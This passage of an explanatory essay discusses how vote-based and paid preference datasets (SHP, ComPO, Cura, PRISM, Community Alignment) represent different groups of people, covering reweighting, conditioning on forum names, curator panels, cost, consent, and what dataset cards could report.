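Even if the builder knew every voter's gender, weighting the votes could make the label worse. Weighting treats 15 women who vote in an engineering forum as a fair sample of all women, but women who stay in a mostly male forum may well be unusual in ways that affect their votes. If 60% of all women would prefer A, a balanced public would prefer A by 60 to 40, and weighting would turn a correct label into a wrong one.

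Reweighting also can't help a group with no voters, because the formula divides by the group's share of the sample, which is zero. A group with one voter can be weighted, but the weight will probably be huge, and that person's preferences then represent the whole group's.

The method works better when a builder knows who the respondents are. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta built Community Alignment, the dataset of choices between chatbot answers with different values. Men made up 69% of its 1,192 annotators in India. The researchers selected a subset of 775 that was 54% male and also close to their targets for age and ethnicity. This left out 35% of the Indian annotators, which amounts to giving them a weight of 0 and the rest a weight of 1. The researchers could do this only because the annotators had stated their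 gender, age and ethnicity.

### Keeping the forum's name on the label

A developer can also use the subreddit recorded with each SHP pair. In *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) tested a simple way to do this, putting the subreddit's name before each question throughout training. Their model learns which answer to give in a particular subreddit, such as r/Conservative or r/AskWomen, instead of which answer to give regardless of forum. This addresses cases where the same question could have come from two forums with different norms.

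They built a new dataset because SHP's forums mostly share an interest in helpful information. The new dataset has 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits on five subjects, chosen so that forums on similar topics would disagree. For example, r/AskHistorians and r/History receive similar questions, but only r/AskHistorians requires sources. They used SHP's timing rule and kept only pairs in which the winner had at least twice the loser's score.

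They first trained reward models with and without the forum's name and measured how often each picked the higher-scoring comment. They then trained models to write answers, using supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers) followed by DPO. GPT-4 judged which of two answers would get more upvotes in the relevant subreddit.

| Subject | Reward model's accuracy, without and with the name | Answers with the name beat answers without it | The right name beats a random one |
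|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65.7%; 66.0% | 56.7% | 52.2% |
| Science | 66.1%; 66.2% | 55.6% | 55.8% |
| History | 64.1%; 65.2% | 62.3% | 56.2% |
| Politics | 63.4%; 64.2% | 59.7% | 58.8% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3%; 64.5% | 55.0% | 54.0% |

The subreddit name improved the reward model's accuracy by at most 1.2 points. It had a clearer effect on written answers, and the drop with a random name shows that the model had learned something about particular forums. The name helped more when a classifier was less able to predict the subreddit from the question. That makes sense, since a question about string theory already indicates roughly where it was posted.

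People also preferred the answers written with the forum's name, by 46.5% to 37.1%, in 717 judgments covering eight subreddits. The gap was wider for r/Conservative (50.6% to 27.6%), though that result comes from only 29 questions, and results for the history forums were mixed. Kumar and colleagues couldn't recruit enough members of each subreddit, so they looked for people who resembled the members. About 42% of these annotators were new to the forum they judged and spent five to ten minutes browsing it before guessing what its members would upvote. An answer that matched an outsider's stereotype of conservatives could have done well. The base model, Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, is also old and small, and annotators marked 14% of its answers as gibberish even with the forum's name.

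The method preserves differences between forums, but a forum is a poor substitute for a demographic group. Suppose women cast 60% of the votes in a forum, and 40% of the women and 80% of the men prefer answer A. Answer A wins with 56% of the vote (0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 80%). A developer who used this forum to represent women would train the model on an answer that most women in the forum rejected.

Women who vote in r/AskWomen chose that forum and follow its rules, so their votes may not match those of women elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes uniform preferences within each community, and warn that it could reinforce echo chambers. The method also requires someone to decide which forum's answer a user should get. A retired woman asking about a boiler bracket may not want the answer r/AskEngineers would upvote, but the subreddits' names don't show which forum's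 answer she would prefer.

### Choosing whose votes count

Cura, the system that He and colleagues trained on public voting histories, predicts how individual community members would vote. A community's administrator names some members as curators, and Cura shows a new post in the main feed if enough of them have upvoted it or probably would. The researchers recommend a threshold of 50%.

Curators can't read everything, so the model uses other people's votes to help predict what a curator would approve of. It uses BERT, an early language model, and adds a token for each user. The token works like a new word whose meaning the model learns from that user's votes. The model takes in a user's token and a post's text, author, subreddit, date and link domain, and outputs the probability that the user would upvote the post. When someone votes on the post, the system trains briefly on that vote and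 updates its predictions. If people who usually agree with a curator upvote it, the curator's predicted approval rises.

Training also reweights votes using only usernames. The more votes a user has cast, the less each one counts, which stops the most active tenth of users from dominating what the model learns.

On a test set with equal numbers of upvotes and downvotes, the model predicted 82% of votes correctly, compared with 66% for a version that predicted only the majority's vote on each post. The full model was right more than 70% of the time even about people who disagreed with the majority, so it hadn't just learned what was popular. Accuracy rose with the number of votes a user had in the training data, from 62% for users with one vote to 73% for those with ten and 80% for those with more than fifty.

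Those figures come from randomly splitting the votes, so the model could have trained on other people's votes on the same post. In a separate test, He and colleagues kept the test posts out of training. Accuracy began at 73% and rose to 82% once the model had received ten other votes on the post.

The choice of curators made a large difference. The researchers mixed 3,000 posts from six political subreddits and compared the predicted approval of different groups. Approval among randomly chosen users correlated at 0.88 with approval among r/Liberal's curators and at 0.00 with approval among r/Conservative's. When the researchers gave equal weight to everyone who had voted at least five times on r/teenagers, the resulting order of posts correlated at only 0.66 with the order by Reddit score. Some of that difference may come from prediction errors or from herding in the original scores, but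 the result suggests that counting occasional voters equally would change many rankings.

A dataset builder could adapt this method by choosing a balanced panel of voters, predicting how each would vote on two comments, and labelling the panel's favourite as preferred. Prediction errors would make these labels less reliable. Suppose 60 of 100 panel members would upvote a comment, and the model predicts each member's vote correctly 73% of the time, whichever way they would vote. It would then predict about 55 upvotes (0.73 × 60 + 0.27 × 40). That is still a majority, but errors might reverse a closer one, especially if the model makes the same mistake about many similar people.

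The larger obstacle is the data. Cura depends on public voting histories, and it predicts votes on posts, not comments. The researchers identified groups such as feminists by their activity in particular subreddits, so balancing a panel by age or education would still require a survey. People who have never voted can't join the panel because the model has no votes from which to learn their taste.

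Someone also has to choose the panel of curators. He et al. argue that this choice is better made openly than left to whoever votes most. They suggest that communities could elect their curators, and recommend asking for the curators' consent because people who dislike their decisions may harass them.

### Asking people directly

Dataset builders who pay people for their preferences can choose whom to invite and record who accepts. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people through Prolific in late 2023 for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants lived in 38 countries and were born in 75, the number often reported as PRISM's coverage. Two samples, from Britain and the United States, matched simplified census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, though the researchers later found some skew and only partly corrected it.

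Participants described their values and background, then talked to chatbots on subjects of their choice. They rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. Unlike a binary label, the number captures some of the strength of a preference, although two people who like an answer equally may rate it differently.

Community Alignment is a larger, newer dataset with annotators from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Meta collected their choices in two waves during 2025. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see how the group split as well as which response won.

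| | SHP | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 385,563 pairs | 27,172 exchanges with chatbots | 233,319 comparisons |
| People | Unknown number of voters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Pay | None | £9 an hour | $28–90 an hour |
| Consent | Voters anonymous, so the builders couldn't ask them | Informed consent, with the option to withdraw | Paid work; annotators knew it would help shape AI |
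| Individual backgrounds | Not recorded | Recorded | Recorded |
| Remaining self-selection | Chose to visit, register and vote | English-speaking Prolific workers who accepted | Workers on a labelling platform who knew some English |

PRISM's participants took 70 minutes on average, so each earned about £10.50. The total was roughly £16,000, or 58p per exchange, before any platform fees. At that rate, matching the 4.8 million pairs in *SHP-2* would cost about £2.8 million if each exchange yielded one pair, and less if it yielded several. A large AI company could easily afford this, but most university groups couldn't.

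Votes are cheaper than paid labels and can also come from more people. Zhang and colleagues count only 115 annotators for the 169,352 comparisons in HH-RLHF, while SHP must reflect the votes of far more people. Paying for labels doesn't make a dataset representative if only a few people supply them.

Paid collections have a clearer advantage on consent. An ethics board approved PRISM, and its participants knew what the research was for. Reddit users who upvoted a bread recipe in 2016 could hardly have expected their votes to help train a chatbot. Kumar and colleagues point out that people sometimes delete their Reddit comments, but there may be no way to make a model trained on them unlearn the preferences.

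Paid samples are also skewed. Kirk and colleagues say that PRISM's participants are disproportionately White, educated and Western, and 99% of the text is in English. In Community Alignment, 66% of comparisons are in other languages, but annotators still had to read instructions in English. People over 55 struggled with the software and often needed help by video call. Education was the hardest trait to balance. About 77% of the American annotators had completed post-secondary education, and the figure is almost the same in the balanced American subset, which was balanced only on age, gender and ethnicity.

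Asking a better sample of people doesn't help if none of the available answers suits them. People can't upvote an opinion nobody posts, and Community Alignment found a similar gap in chatbots' answers. It surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared the values in their preferred answers with those in 21 models' answers. In English, the models' answers covered only 41% of people's preferences. When the researchers asked one model for four separate answers to an everyday question, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average, so people who wanted such an answer usually couldn't choose one.

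Their solution was to have a model write all the answers together, with an instruction to represent diverse values. This raised the coverage of traditional values to 60%. Models fine-tuned on answers written this way expressed a chosen set of values better than their original versions about 70% to 90% of the time, while models fine-tuned on separately written answers did so little more often than chance. GPT-4o labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so the test shows that varied answers make a preference easier to learn but doesn't show whether people liked the outcome.

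PRISM provides direct evidence that it matters who is sampled. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of participants, let each group pick its favourite of the 21 chatbots, and checked how other people had rated that choice. In the American data, representative groups of 100 made better choices for the population than groups of 100 men did. Groups of 100 White people seemed to do slightly better than representative groups for the population as a whole, but worse for people who weren't White.

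Americans chose even the most popular chatbot only 45% of the time when they saw it beside three random others. A representative sample gives a better estimate of what the public wants, but no single model could have been most people's first choice.

Developers can combine sources. They could train a model first on forum votes and then on a smaller dataset, as Askell and colleagues did, and choose a balanced one such as PRISM for the second round. The votes would supply volume, and the smaller dataset would add preferences from people whose backgrounds are known. Developers would need to test whether the second round removed tastes the model learned in the first, such as Reddit voters' liking for flippant jokes, or only hid them on questions like those in the second round.

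### What a dataset card could report

Builders who can't correct a skew can still describe it. PRISM's data statement gives the participants' demographics, the dates of collection, the pay and the instructions. It even mentions two cyberattacks that interrupted people's conversations. Nobody can list the demographics of anonymous voters, but much of the other information is available for vote-based datasets too:

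| What to report | Where a builder can get it |
|---|---|
| Forums and their shares | Count the pairs from each forum, as SHP's card already does |
| Dates | Count comments by year, and give the date of the last score update |
| Removal rates | Save comments as they appear, then check which ones moderators remove |
| Vote counts | Estimate them for posts from the score and the percentage of upvotes |
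| Intended population | State whose preferences the labels are meant to describe |

People voted on a comment sometime between the date it was posted and the date its score was last updated, but the exact dates are unknown. Removal rates are easiest to collect while a forum is active. For an old dataset, a builder may have to rely on published estimates, such as Zhao and colleagues' figures, and say that those figures cover posts instead of comments.

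Vote counts take a little arithmetic. If a post has a score of S, and a fraction u of its votes are upvotes, then

total votes = (S − 1) / (2u − 1).

The number of votes on a post can be estimated from its score and upvote percentage. For example, a post with a score of 101 and 75% upvotes has had about 200 votes, 150 up and 50 down. The estimate becomes unreliable as the upvote percentage approaches 50%, and SHP doesn't include the percentage for comments. Still, the estimate would show whether a few dozen people or several thousand had voted on a typical post.

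Dataset creators can state the intended population in one sentence, which tells users which population to compare the sample with. Zhang and colleagues say they aimed to match users of generative AI in each of their five countries, explain where they fell short, and warn against treating the balanced subset as fully representative. SHP's card could describe its labels as the preferences of people who voted in 18 large, English-language subreddits on posts from before 2023. A developer building a cooking assistant for Brazil would then know to collect some preferences there before relying on SHP's labels.
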